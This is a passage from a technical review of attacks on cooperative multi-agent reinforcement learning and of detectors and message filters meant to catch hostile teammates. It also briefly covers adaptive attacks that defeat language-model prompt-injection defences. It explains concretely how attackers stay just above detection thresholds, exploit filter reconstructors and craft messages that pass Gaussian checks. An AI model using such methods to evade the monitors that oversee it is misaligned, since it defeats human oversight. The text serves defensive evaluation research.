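A perfect illusory attack changes observations but keeps the divergence at zero. No test of the victim's observations and actions can detect it more reliably than guessing.

The paper's simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker that always shows the wrong state reduces the expected return from 1 to 0, but it also swaps how often the victim sees each state. A perfect illusory attack shows the wrong state every time the less common state occurs and half the time the more common one occurs. The victim still sees the two states in their usual proportions, and its expected return falls to 1/6.

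Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested attacks on four simulated control tasks. For the perfect attack, they replaced the victim's first observation with its mirror image, which was just as likely to occur. They then showed the victim a simulation that responded realistically to its actions but was unrelated to its true situation. They trained a second attacker with reinforcement learning to do damage while keeping the divergence small. The detector raised false alarms in about 3% of normal episodes.

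| Task | Normal return | Return under perfect attack | Episodes flagged | Return under learned attack | Episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,205 | 3.0% | −980 | 3.6% |
| CartPole | 500 | 30 | 3.1% | 11 | 3.7% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 6 | 2.9% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | 679 | 3.1% | −261 | 1.6% |

The same detector flagged 96% to 100% of episodes under earlier attacks, which could change observations by the same amount but were not designed to avoid detection. Ten volunteers found 32% of video clips with a learned illusory attack suspicious, compared with 34% of normal clips and over 80% of clips with the earlier attacks. The detector's 0% detection rate in HalfCheetah is below its false-alarm rate, so the false observations there may have been more regular than real ones. A test for data that look too normal might detect such attacks.

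The conditions favour the attacker, which controls every observation, knows how the environment responds to actions, and can sample the victim's behaviour. During the attack, the victim receives no reward signal that might reveal a problem. A perfect attack also needs randomness or symmetry to exploit. But a hostile teammate usually controls only its own messages, so its false messages have to agree with observations and other messages that it can't change and may not know.

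### Predicting what a teammate will do

An attacker without that much control has to trade damage against the risk of detection. *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023) measured this trade-off for an attacker that controls one agent's actions. The detectors monitor teammates' actions but not their messages.

Each agent trains one recurrent network per teammate. The network takes the agent's own history of observations and actions and predicts the probability of each action the teammate might take next. Training uses 20,000 episodes of normal play, so it needs no simulated attacks. At step $t$, the teammate takes action $a_t$, and its score is

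$$z_t = \log\frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)},$$

where $p_t$ is the predicted distribution. The score is 0 for the most probable action and negative for any other. The detector averages $z_t$ over a window of recent steps and flags the teammate when the average $c_t$ falls below a threshold $\beta$. Dividing by the highest probability allows for how confident the prediction is. If five actions are equally likely, all of them score 0 and the step provides no evidence.

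Because the scores are averaged, an attacker can offset harmful actions by taking the most probable action more often than an honest agent would. Suppose the network always predicts probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three actions. The actions then score 0, −0.69 and −1.79, and an honest agent averages −0.39. If the threshold is −0.6, an attacker that otherwise takes the most probable action can take the least probable one on about a third of steps without its average falling below the threshold, compared with a tenth of steps for an honest agent.

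### The worst attacker that stays above the threshold

To find out how much damage such an attacker could do, Kazari and colleagues assume that it knows every observer's predictions and thresholds. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if the expected value of $c_t$ stays at or above the threshold for every observer at every step. Such an attack can still be detected, because scores vary from episode to episode. If the attacker's expected score is right at the threshold, its actual score will often fall below it and trigger an alarm.

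The worst such attack is the one that minimises the team's return while meeting all these constraints. That problem is intractable, because each constraint depends on a window of past steps. Kazari and colleagues replace the constraints with a single one for each observer $i$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1} z_t^i\Big] \ge \frac{\beta^i}{1-\gamma}.$$

Any attack that meets the original constraints also meets this one. If the expected average over every window is at least $\beta^i$, so is the expected average $S_T$ over the first $T$ steps, for every $T$. The discounted sum is a weighted combination of these averages:

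$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}z_t = \sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\gamma^{T-1}T\,S_T.$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the combination is also at least $\beta^i$ in expectation. The relaxed problem therefore allows every expectedly undetectable attack, and possibly others, so its worst attack does at least as much damage as the original problem's. Solving the relaxed problem exactly would give a defender an upper bound on the damage. The bound may be loose, because the relaxed problem also allows an attacker to behave normally at first and attack openly later, when discounting gives its scores less weight.

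To look for a solution, Kazari and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which turn constraints into penalties. The attacker's reward at each step becomes

$$-R_t + \sum_i \lambda_i z_t^i,$$

where $R_t$ is the team's reward and $\lambda_i$ sets how much the attacker cares about looking normal to observer $i$. In principle, the method alternates between training the attacker and adjusting each $\lambda_i$. If the attacker is too conspicuous to observer $i$, then $\lambda_i$ rises; if it has room to spare, $\lambda_i$ falls. This reaches the exact optimum only if the predictor never gives any action a probability near zero, some policy meets the constraints with room to spare, and the training finds a nearly optimal attacker each time.

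The last condition is doubtful because deep reinforcement learning often produces a mediocre policy. An attacker with such a policy does less damage than the bound allows, and might even do less than the worst expectedly undetectable attack. A defender therefore cannot treat the damage measured in an experiment as the most an attacker could do. Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers at several fixed values of $\lambda$ instead of solving for a particular threshold, so their results show a trade-off but do not establish the bound.

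Against attackers that ignored the detector, these were the AUCs for telling attacked episodes from normal ones:

| Task | Attacker chooses the agent's actions | Attacker alters the agent's observations |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, 5 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft II, 10 agents | 1 | 0.999 |
| Tag (3 agents hunt a prey) | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | 0.979 | 0.873 |

In the larger StarCraft II battle, the detector caught these attacks in under 10 steps on average, with almost no false alarms. This is partly because it assigned some available actions very low probabilities, and an attacker that ignores the detector is likely to choose one of them.

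Attackers that took the detector into account were harder to catch, but in three of the four tasks, the less often the detector flagged them, the better the team did. In the foraging task, however, one attacker did as much damage as the unrestricted attacker while the detector flagged only about 20% of its episodes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents' observations had too little in common for the agents to predict each other well, or because the task required such precise coordination that a small deviation was enough to ruin it. This weakness was not apparent from the detector's AUC against a fixed attacker in the same task, which was 0.979.

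### Continuous actions

The 2023 detector needs a short list of possible actions. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. The network now predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$, and the score becomes

$$z_t = -\tfrac12 (a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1}(a_t-\mu_t).$$

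The score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the action is from the prediction relative to the uncertainty in each direction. If the Gaussian is accurate and the action consists of $d$ numbers, an honest agent's score has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$ in every situation, so the detector can compare scores from different situations directly. It runs two CUSUM sums, one for scores that are too low and one for scores that are too high, so an agent that always takes the most predictable action also looks suspicious.

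The new attackers could observe these scores and paid a penalty proportional to $|z_t + d/2|$. The table gives their damage as a share of the damage done by an attacker without the penalty, calculated from the average returns:

| Task | No penalty | Smaller penalty | Larger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker (5 robots carry a package) | AUC 0.996 | 89% of damage, AUC 0.929 | 81% of damage, AUC 0.954 |
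| Tag | AUC 0.993 | 99% of damage, AUC 0.988 | 88% of damage, AUC 0.968 |
| World Comm (4 agents chase another) | AUC 0.995 | 90% of damage, AUC 0.992 | 69% of damage, AUC 0.912 |
| Pistonball (10 pistons move a ball) | AUC 0.999 | 91% of damage, AUC 0.907 | 61% of damage, AUC 0.876 |

In Kazari and colleagues' own comparison in World Comm, an attacker that took random actions lowered the team's return from 37.6 to 30.4, and the AUC against it was only 0.677. This contradicts their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can remain even partly undetected. They call the loss negligible, but it is 19% of the return and about two thirds of the damage done by the attacker without a penalty.

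The trained attackers were not the worst possible. The random attacker did almost as much damage as the attacker with the larger penalty, whose AUC was 0.912, and was much harder to detect. Either training did not find the best attack or the penalty was a poor measure of the risk of detection. In Multiwalker, the larger penalty even made the attacker easier to detect.

### From predicted actions to predicted messages

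A detector that watches actions may miss a teammate that sends false messages. Xue and colleagues' compromised sender changes only its messages, so the agents it deceives are the ones that behave strangely. For example, if a false message from car A leads car B to drive into an occupied crossing, the detector could flag car B instead of car A.

The 2025 method would carry over to messages with few changes. The receiver would train the network on honest episodes to predict each sender's next message from its own history, then score the message that arrives. It could do this before acting on the message, whereas an observed action may already have done harm. The predicted mean could also replace a flagged message, as in MARO. The network would have to be larger. A message of 64 numbers would require 64 outputs for the mean and 2,080 for the covariance matrix, compared with 20 in total for the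 five-number actions in Tag.

An attacker can also move longer messages further from the prediction without being flagged. The expected score, $-d/2$, corresponds to a squared distance of $d$ from the prediction. An attacker that knows the prediction can send any message at exactly that distance, in whichever direction does the most harm, and neither CUSUM sum will ever grow. If a message has 64 numbers whose prediction errors are uncorrelated, the attacker could shift one number eight standard deviations from its predicted value and set the other 63 to theirs. A separate limit on each number would prevent this particular attack.

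A single Gaussian is also a poor model for messages that fall into distinct clusters, as CommNet's did at the traffic junction. Suppose honest senders encode "occupied" as 1 and "clear" as −1. When the receiver's sensor reads "clear" in the example above, the chance that the junction is occupied is 6/62, or about 10%. The best-fitting Gaussian then has a mean of −0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.59. A false "clear" is only 0.3 standard deviations from the mean, while a true "occupied" is 3.1 away. When the sensor has missed a car, a detector with a three-sigma threshold would therefore pass the false message and flag the true one. A network that predicted the probability of each cluster would avoid this distortion, but it would still assign a low probability to an honest warning that contradicts the sensor, because such warnings are rare.

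## Tests against attackers trained on the filter

An attacker that can practise against a filter may find messages that the filter handles badly. Researchers can simulate this by freezing the filter and training an attacker on the protected team. Xue et al. and Mitchell et al. both tested their own filters this way, and both filters lost much of their effect.

### Retraining the attacker

After their detector and reconstructor had learned to counter the original attacker, Xue and colleagues froze both and retrained the attacker, which had to learn from the team's reward which messages still did harm. In the predator-prey game with CommNet, the team's return gradually fell by about 30% when failed catches carried no penalty and by about 20% when they did. NDQ's win rate in StarCraft II also fell significantly. Xue and colleagues report no such test for TarMAC.

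The original attacker had cut the unprotected teams' returns to 23 and 20. If the later falls started from roughly the normal returns of 38 and 30, the retrained attacker cut the protected teams' returns to about 27 and 24. The filter would then still undo about a quarter of the damage in one version and two fifths in the other. These estimates are rough because both attackers may have been below full strength. Xue and colleagues had stopped the original one at a preset return, and an attacker with access to the filter's parameters might have done more damage than the retrained one.

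They didn't examine what the retrained attacker sent, so it is unclear which module it defeated. It may have learned to send plausible lies that the detector doesn't flag, or to exploit the reconstructor. In the invented example of four cars, the reconstructor subtracts the attacker's usual offset of (−1.5, 0.9, 0) from flagged messages. An attacker that knows this can add the offset to the lie it wants to deliver. To convince car B that car A is far from the crossing, it sends (−2.1, 1.3, 0.1). The detector flags the message, the reconstructor subtracts the offset, and B receives (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1), which is what a distant car would send. A better detector would not prevent this attack, because the attack depends on the message being flagged.

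### Growing populations of filters and attackers

Retraining the filter on the new attacker would only give the attacker a new target. Xue and colleagues instead treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the filter's payoff is the team's expected return and the attacker's payoff is the same number with the sign reversed. The aim is to find

$$\max_{\zeta}\ \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \xi, \zeta\Big],$$

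where $\zeta$ is the defender's policy and $\xi$ the attacker's. This is the defence whose return against its own worst attacker is highest. Nobody can search all filters and attackers, so their method, R-MACRL, builds up a small population of each:

1. Play every filter in the population against every attacker and record the team's average return in a table.
2. Solve the table as a game. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of probability mixtures such that neither side can do better by changing only its own mixture.
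3. Train a new attacker against the current mixture of filters, and a new filter against the current mixture of attackers. Each is an approximate best response.
4. Add both to the populations, fill in the missing entries of the table, and repeat until training finds nothing new or the rounds run out.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced this procedure as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). In R-MACRL, the final defence is a mixture of filters, each with a probability of being used.

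Here is an example with invented team returns:

| | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter F1 | 36 | 24 |
| Filter F2 | 30 | 36 |

The populations start with only F1 and A1. In the first round, the new attacker trained against F1 is A2, which cuts the return from 36 to 24. The new filter trained against A1 is F1 again, so the filter population doesn't grow. With F1 as the only filter, the attacker's best mixture is to use A2 every time.

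In the second round, the filter trained against A2 is F2, which raises the return to 36. The attacker's best response to F1 is still A2. The table is now complete, and the defender chooses the probability $p$ of using F1 so that both attackers do equally well:

$$36p + 30(1-p) = 24p + 36(1-p).$$

This gives $p = 1/3$ and a return of 32 against either attacker. The return could fall to 24 with F1 alone and to 30 with F2 alone. At equilibrium, the attacker plays A1 two thirds of the time and A2 one third.

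The mixture also prevents a cycle. If each side trained only against the other's latest policy, F1 would lead to A2, A2 to F2, F2 back to A1, and A1 back to F1. The defender would never settle on a policy that handles both attackers.

### What the R-MACRL scores measure

Xue and colleagues compare R-MACRL with the single filter by "expected utility", meaning the expected team return:

| Communication method and task | R-MACRL | Single filter |
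|---|---|---|
| CommNet, no penalty | 41.75 ± 0.00 | 40.74 ± 0.23 |
| CommNet, penalty | 35.38 ± 1.28 | 31.91 ± 0.94 |
| TarMAC, easy junction | −4.08 ± 0.04 | −4.24 ± 0.08 |
| TarMAC, hard junction | −9.33 ± 0.29 | −9.80 ± 0.08 |
| NDQ, exploding units | 12.36 ± 0.26 | 11.32 ± 0.15 |
| NDQ, scout | 17.70 ± 0.16 | 16.33 ± 0.54 |

R-MACRL is ahead in all six tasks, by 2% to 11%, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of them. But Xue and colleagues don't specify which attackers the expectation covers, which affects what the comparison means.

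If they averaged over the attackers that R-MACRL produced, the mixture had an advantage, because its filters had trained against those attackers and the single filter had not. An average can also hide a real improvement in the worst case. In the invented table, F1 earns 36 against A1 and 24 against A2. It averages 32 against the attacker's equilibrium mixture, the same as the defender's mixture, although its worst case is 8 points lower. With equal weights on the two attackers, F1 averages 30.

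An average over known attackers doesn't measure the loss to a newly trained one. Suppose a third round produces an attacker A3 against which F1 earns 27 and F2 earns 24. The mixture then earns 27/3 + 24 × 2/3 = 25, which is 7 below the 32 it earned in the table and 1 above F1's worst case.

In game theory, a policy's exploitability is its outcome against the worst possible opponent. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that exploitability can rise from one PSRO round to the next. It gives a small game in which total exploitability (what both players could gain by exploiting each other's policy, added together) starts at 2. After one round, the solver puts all its weight on each player's second strategy, because that beats the first. But a third strategy, not yet in the population, beats the second by more, so total exploitability rises to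 4. Playing the first strategy two thirds of the time and the second one third would have reduced it to 4/3. The original PSRO reaches an equilibrium if it runs to the end with exact best responses, because in the worst case it adds every strategy in the game. In large games, however, researchers stop early and use reinforcement learning to approximate the best responses. Xue and colleagues don't report how many rounds they ran.

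According to *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, policies trained only against equilibrium opponents may not cope with situations that those opponents never create. A message filter has the same weakness, because a new attacker can send messages unlike any that the population used.

Exploitability can instead be approximated by freezing a policy and training a new opponent to beat it, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) do in *Approximate Exploitability*. In small games, the result approaches the exact value. In large ones, the trained opponents learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, a method for mastering board games through self-play. Xue and colleagues did essentially the same test on their single filter when they retrained the attacker. They don't report doing it on the R-MACRL mixture, so their results don't show whether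 the mixture would have lost less than 30% and 20%.

### Scores above the normal return

The CommNet scores are also puzzling. They are supposed to be for a team under attack, yet 41.75 and 35.38 exceed the normal returns of about 38 and 30 implied by the earlier experiments. Even the single filter's scores exceed those returns. Rounding can't explain the difference. If the normal return were 42, a fall to 23 would be a 45% drop, but Xue and colleagues report 40%.

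They offer no explanation. The scores may come from separately trained teams with higher normal returns. Standen and colleagues trained teams for a very similar predator-prey game that also penalised failed catches. Those teams earned 42.4 when they shared observations and 38.8 with RIAL, so a normal return above 35 is achievable.

Another possibility is that Xue and colleagues measured the return differently from one experiment to the next. With two hostile cars instead of one, the R-MACRL score for TarMAC improves from −4.08 to −0.70 at the easy junction and from −9.33 to −0.90 at the hard one. A second attacker is very unlikely to improve a team's score that much. The ±0.00 interval on the first CommNet score is also odd, since the prey move at random and the team, attacker and filter all have to be trained.

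These problems affect both columns of the table, so R-MACRL may still be better than the single filter. But it isn't possible to work out how much of the attack's damage R-MACRL undoes.

### An attacker with full knowledge of the filter

Mitchell and colleagues tested their correlation-based filter on an omniscient attacker as well. In their image-classification task, the attacker is a network that turns the honest message into the one it sends. They first trained it with a penalty for sending messages far from the honest one, because otherwise it might never find messages to which the filter gave any weight. They then removed the penalty and trained it to do as much damage as possible.

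The filter removed only 15% of the loss that this attacker added, compared with 99.7% for the naive attacker and 97.5% for the cautious one. The honest agents' accuracy fell to 63.5%, from 76.2% with the filter and no attacker. The filter consistently gave the other attackers low confidence weights but often failed to do so with this one, which explains the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless call the result impressive, because the need to get past the filter made the attack much weaker. The strongest attack on unfiltered agents increased their loss by 578%, while the strongest attack on filtered agents increased it by 29%. Nearly all of that reduction came from the messages themselves being less harmful, since the messages designed to get past the filter increased the loss by only 34% even when it was switched off.

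Both readings are correct, but they answer different questions. The 15% describes how well the filter handles one particular set of messages. For a designer deciding whether to install the filter, the relevant comparison is between the strongest attack on a team without it and the strongest attack on a team with it:

| Task and measure | No attacker | Strongest attack tested, no filter | Strongest attack tested, with filter | Recovered share |
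|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, accuracy | 75.0% | 50.2% | 63.5% | 54% |
| Grid coverage, share of a cooperative team's | 100% | 64% | 80% | 44% |

By these measures, the filter undoes about half the damage. The improvement in loss looks far larger because loss magnifies confident mistakes.

In the coverage task, the filter kept the naive self-interested agent from covering more ground than the average honest agent, but the omniscient agent covered more than twice as much as an honest one. Mitchell and colleagues write that the omniscient agent failed to learn better deceptive messages even though it trained with the filter. Their training setup may be partly responsible, because during training they calculated the confidence weights as if all agents could hear each other, whereas in the test, agents heard only those within range. They acknowledge that this made deception harder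 to learn. An attacker trained under the test conditions might therefore push coverage below 80%.

Omniscient attackers also did more damage to the filter they had trained on than to the other filter. The attacker trained on Mitchell and colleagues' simpler filter, which checks each message on its own, added 0.312 to the loss under that filter but only 0.008 under the correlation filter. The attacker trained on the correlation filter added 0.148 under that filter and 0.106 under the simpler one, even though the correlation filter is the better of the two. Comparing two filters using an attacker trained on only one of them therefore favours the other.

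### Choosing which messages to alter

An attacker also has to decide which messages to alter. Standen and colleagues compared altering random messages with altering the ones the receiver's network was most sensitive to. They tested 30 scenarios, combining five environments, two communication methods and three attack rates. In 29 of them, the targeted attack did at least as much damage as the random one.

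The size of the advantage varied. These are the team's rewards when agents shared their observations and the attacker tried to induce the action that the victim considered worst:

| Environment | Share of steps attacked | No attack | Random messages altered | Most sensitive messages altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey with diagonal moves | about 75% | 35.6 | 23.2 | 19.4 |
| Small traffic junction | about 50% | −1.33 | −7.52 | −9.82 |
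| Large traffic junction | about 50% | −28.2 | −227.7 | −218.4 |

Targeting increased the damage by about a third in the first two cases and not at all in the third. On the large junction, the attacker's goal mattered far more than targeting. An attack that only tried to change the victim's action to any other action left the reward at about −31, hardly worse than normal.

Standen and colleagues report that the complete attack, which also chose the victim and when to attack, did the most damage in half the scenarios. In those scenarios, it improved on the alternatives by an average of 42%.

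Standen and colleagues studied only undefended agents and left defences to future work, so their results don't show whether targeted attacks get past a filter. These attacks could matter more when a filter is present, because an attacker that needs fewer altered messages to do the same damage gives a detector less evidence. But the messages that influence a receiver most may also be the ones that a context-based detector checks best.

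### Lessons from image classifiers and language models

Message filters closely resemble an earlier defence for image classifiers. *MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combined a detector, which rejects images that look unlike normal ones, with a "reformer", which moves the remaining images closer to normal ones. On handwritten digits, it restored accuracy to above 99% against nine of ten attacks not designed to evade it. An attacker with full knowledge could fool the reformer every time, so Meng and Chen trained several versions and picked one at random for each use. This raised accuracy to 80% against attackers who didn't know the parameters. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) defeated this version too. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 detectors and reformers of their own and searched for images that fooled all of them. These images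 also fooled the real defence 99% of the time on digits and 100% of the time on small colour photographs, though the attacker had to change the images more, by an average of 37% for digits and 50% for photographs. A related defence, which has only a reconstructor, moved attacked images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

R-MACRL also chooses randomly among filters, so an attack like the one that defeated MagNet might work against it. Keeping the filters' parameters secret might not help much if an attacker can train similar filters of its own. R-MACRL could be easier to attack than MagNet because a hostile teammate can replace its whole message, while changes to an image have to be small enough for a person not to notice. But an image attacker controls the classifier's entire input, whereas a receiver may have observations and other messages that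 a hostile teammate can't change, which could make R-MACRL harder to attack.

Many other defences have failed as MagNet did. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers defeated ten detection methods in one study, seven of nine defences in a second, and thirteen defences in a third. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language-model agents, adds that the designers of those thirteen had already tested them against adaptive attackers, but the attacks they used were too weak.

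The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences against prompts that make a model break its rules or obey an outsider. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near zero. Two of the defences stopped all but as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but over 95% of attacks from an automated search succeeded against them. Some of the twelve were trained on examples of known attacks, much as Xue and colleagues train their filter. Nasr and colleagues used several kinds of attack, including reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 participants. They argue that a defence isn't robust if any one of these succeeds, and that testers shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's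 computing power.

*AutoDojo* tests ten defences with an attacker that adapts to each one without access to its internals. Fixed tests often overestimated how well the defences worked, and many defences either remained insecure or made the agent much less useful. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations still use a fixed attack and that few report false alarms. It also criticises benchmarks that test agents one at a time and so miss coordinated attacks. Reliance on fixed attacks is also a problem in research on learned messages. For example, Murimi's 2026 detector for traffic lights was tested only against attacks that were not adapted to it.

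### What a convincing test would report

The main result should be the team's lowest return against any attacker, with the filter and team frozen, because an average over attackers hides the cases an adversary would choose. Attacker training can get stuck, so the tester should train many attackers from different random starts. If each run has a one-in-five chance of finding a serious weakness, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time ($0.8^5$), and twenty will all miss it about 1% of the time ($0.8^{20}$).

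The attackers should also differ in method. One could learn from the team's reward alone, as Xue and colleagues' did. Another could use the filter's parameters and gradients, and a third could start from plausible lies taken from recorded honest messages. The evaluation should state what each attacker knew and how long it trained, not just label it "adaptive". Ma and colleagues, for example, define their "learned adaptive attack" as one trained to minimise the victim's reward, with knowledge of that reward, and an attacker trained before the filter was installed could fit that definition.

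A trained attacker should do at least as much damage as any fixed attacker, and its learning curve should have levelled off. Otherwise, the attack may be too weak to be informative. The team should also have finished learning its task, because damage measured on a partly trained team means little. In Standen and colleagues' navigation game, several attacks raised the reward from 1.56 to about 2, which suggests that the team hadn't finished learning.

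To put the worst return in context, a tester would need these reference points:

- The team's return without an attacker, both with and without the filter.
- The worst return without the filter, against attackers trained for just as long.
- The return of a team that ignores all messages, since a filter that does worse than this under attack is not worth having.
- The detection rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold the team actually uses.

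The tester should repeat the attack with hostile agents that train together, and also with a larger number of hostile agents than the designer assumed. Mitchell and colleagues' filter failed even against fixed attackers when there were more of them than it was designed to handle.

The most informative experiment missing from R-MACRL would be to freeze the final mixture, train new attackers against it and against the single filter with the same budget, and compare the worst return for each.

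## What happens when honest messages change

In the tests so far, honest messages mostly came from the distribution that the designers used to build the filter. In a deployed team, that distribution can change after the filter is trained. This change, called message drift, can cause false alarms even without an attacker.

### Why honest messages change

Further training is the most direct cause of changes in honest messages. Agents that keep learning together can change which vector stands for which situation, because the team's reward depends on what receivers do, not on which vectors the agents use.

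Replacing a teammate can change the code more abruptly. Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, trained 25 pairs of agents separately on the same task. In each pair, a drone sees which of four sectors contains the goal and sends one of four symbols to a ground vehicle, which has to drive there. Pairs that had trained together succeeded 98.0% of the time. When a drone from one run directed a vehicle from another, success fell to 14.4%, below the 24.2% of a scripted controller that used no messages. The best translation between codes that Chauhan and Bera could construct still left at least 77% of the gap. Every symbol from the new drone is valid, so a filter that checks each message in isolation would not flag any of them.

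Changes in a sender's surroundings also affect what it reports. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes changes in what an agent observes, such as a smudge on a camera lens, from changes in how the environment works, such as different gravity. A sender with a smudged lens still reports honestly, because its policy responds as trained to what it observed, but its message may be wrong about the world.

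If a filter checks the combined message, such as CommNet's average, with a fixed threshold, it raises more false alarms when the team shrinks. Suppose each agent's message is an independent number with a standard deviation of 1. In a team of ten, each agent receives the average of nine messages, which has a standard deviation of 1/3. If the team shrinks to five, each agent receives the average of four messages, which has a standard deviation of 1/2. The original three-sigma threshold is then only two sigma, and false alarms rise from 0.3% to 4.6%.

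A noisier channel has a similar effect. If noise doubles the variance of received messages, a three-sigma threshold flags 3.4% of them. Strictly speaking, the noise has corrupted all the flagged messages, but most may still be more useful than any replacement.

### Changes in frequency and changes in meaning

Let $p(o)$ be how often senders observe $o$, and let $p(m \mid o)$ be the probability that they send message $m$ when they do. Message $m$ then occurs with frequency

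$$p(m) = \sum_o p(m \mid o)\,p(o).$$

If only $p(o)$ changes, messages keep their meaning but some become more common. If $p(m \mid o)$ changes, the code itself is different.

Honest messages can trigger many false alarms simply because some kinds become more common. Suppose a detector flags the rarest 1% of honest messages, and all of these report blocked roads. If blocked roads become ten times as common, the false-alarm rate rises to 10%, and the filter discards reports that the team now needs more often.

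Comparing messages with the receiver's context can prevent this. In the earlier junction example, the receiver compares each report of "occupied" or "clear" with its own sensor. If the junction becomes occupied 60% of the time instead of 30%, the evidence from an honest sender's messages still averages −0.25 nats per step, which favors honesty.

A change in meaning is harder to handle. Suppose an honest replacement sender uses the two symbols the other way round, with the junction occupied 30% of the time. The average evidence against it is

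$$0.14(-0.744) + 0.56(1.131) + 0.24(0.642) + 0.06(-0.255) \approx 0.668$$

nats per step. The receiver accuses this sender after about 10 steps, compared with 37 for the random liar.

The filter should reject honest messages that have changed if the receiver would misread them, but not if the sender and receiver have learned the new code together and only the filter is out of date.

### A filter that stopped helping

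Piazza and Behzadan tested what happens when the team keeps learning but the filter stays fixed, using the grid-coverage task with a self-interested agent. They trained five cooperative agents for 6 million steps, then trained the self-interested agent for 6 million while the cooperative policy stayed fixed. Finally, they froze the self-interested agent and trained the cooperative agents alongside it for another 6 million. Each test used three cooperative agents and one self-interested agent.

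Their filter used a variational autoencoder, the kind of encoder–decoder network that Mitchell and colleagues build on. The network had learned from messages recorded before the extra training. The filter rejected a message if the vector the network generated for it exceeded a fixed length. It had performed roughly as well as their own defence on the original messages, but after the extra training it rejected many honest messages and no longer helped.

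Piazza and Behzadan think the new messages probably fell outside the distribution the filter had learned. Nothing in the extra training discouraged the agents from sending such messages. The retrained team may also have needed the filter less. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's version of the experiment, retraining alone restored most of the return the cooperative agents had lost. When there is less damage to prevent, a filter's false alarms can more easily outweigh its benefit.

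### Checking actions against reports

The rival defence compares a sender's actions with its messages, and it requires every agent to send its observation in a readable form. Suppose a sender reports that the cells to its east are covered and those to its west are new, then moves east. A receiver in that position would have gone west, so the move is evidence that the report was false.

To measure the mismatch, receiver $i$ takes the observation $o_j$ that sender $j$ reported and computes

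$$\hat\rho = V(o_j, \pi_i(o_j)) - V(o_j, a_j).$$

Here $\pi_i(o_j)$ is the action the receiver's own policy would choose, $a_j$ is the action the sender took, and $V$ is the receiver's estimate of an action's value. The action counts as consistent if $\hat\rho$ is below a threshold. In the example, if going west is worth 1.0 and going east 0.2, the mismatch is 0.8.

The receiver keeps a trust probability for each sender, which starts at 1. Let $C_t$ and $I_t$ be the numbers of consistent and inconsistent actions up to step $t$. If the latest action is exactly the one the receiver would have chosen, trust rises by $sC_t/t$; otherwise it falls by $sI_t/t$. A harmless deviation therefore does not lower trust in a sender if $I_t = 0$.

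Piazza and Behzadan set the multiplier $s$ to 3.7, so trust changes very quickly. Suppose the receiver keeps trust between 0 and 1, and two of a sender's first ten actions are inconsistent, including the tenth. After the tenth action, trust falls by 3.7 × 0.2 = 0.74, from 1 to 0.26. One consistent action then restores it to 1. Even a sender with seven inconsistent actions out of ten would regain full trust after one consistent action, since 3.7 × 4/11 is about 1.3. An attacker could exploit this by behaving well just before an important lie. The method also can't stop a first lie, because the receiver acts on the message before it sees the sender's next move.

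This defence performed as well after the extra training as before. The readable observations kept their meaning, and the receivers checked actions against their current policy, which the extra training had updated for all cooperative agents. A teammate with a different policy could look dishonest simply because it prefers other actions. Piazza and Behzadan suggest that such a teammate could publish the network that evaluates its actions.

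The experiment is only weak evidence of how the full filter by Mitchell and colleagues would cope with drift. It covers one environment, and the short paper shows the results as curves without exact figures. The fixed length limit is also a crude substitute for the full filter, which compares neighbours' messages.

The choice of attacker also favours the action check. A self-interested agent has to act on what it really sees to earn its reward, which exposes its lies. An attacker that only wants to hurt the team could act as if its lies were true.

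Piazza and Behzadan also report that their defence tends towards distrust, because it wrongly distrusted honest agents more often than it trusted the hostile one. This may be partly because each cooperative agent judged two honest senders and only one hostile one, which gave it more chances to wrongly distrust than to wrongly trust.

### How false alarms swamp correct flags

If attacks are rare, a small rise in the false-alarm rate can make nearly every flag wrong. Suppose each of ten agents sends a separate message to each of the other nine at every step, which makes 90 messages per step, or 5,400 in a 60-step episode. Suppose also that in one episode out of a hundred, one sender is hostile and corrupts all 540 of its messages, and that the detector catches 95% of corrupted messages.

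| Over 100 episodes | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms after drift |
|---|---|---|
| Honest messages | 539,460 | 539,460 |
| Corrupted messages | 540 | 540 |
| Correct flags | 513 | 513 |
| False alarms | 5,395 | 53,946 |
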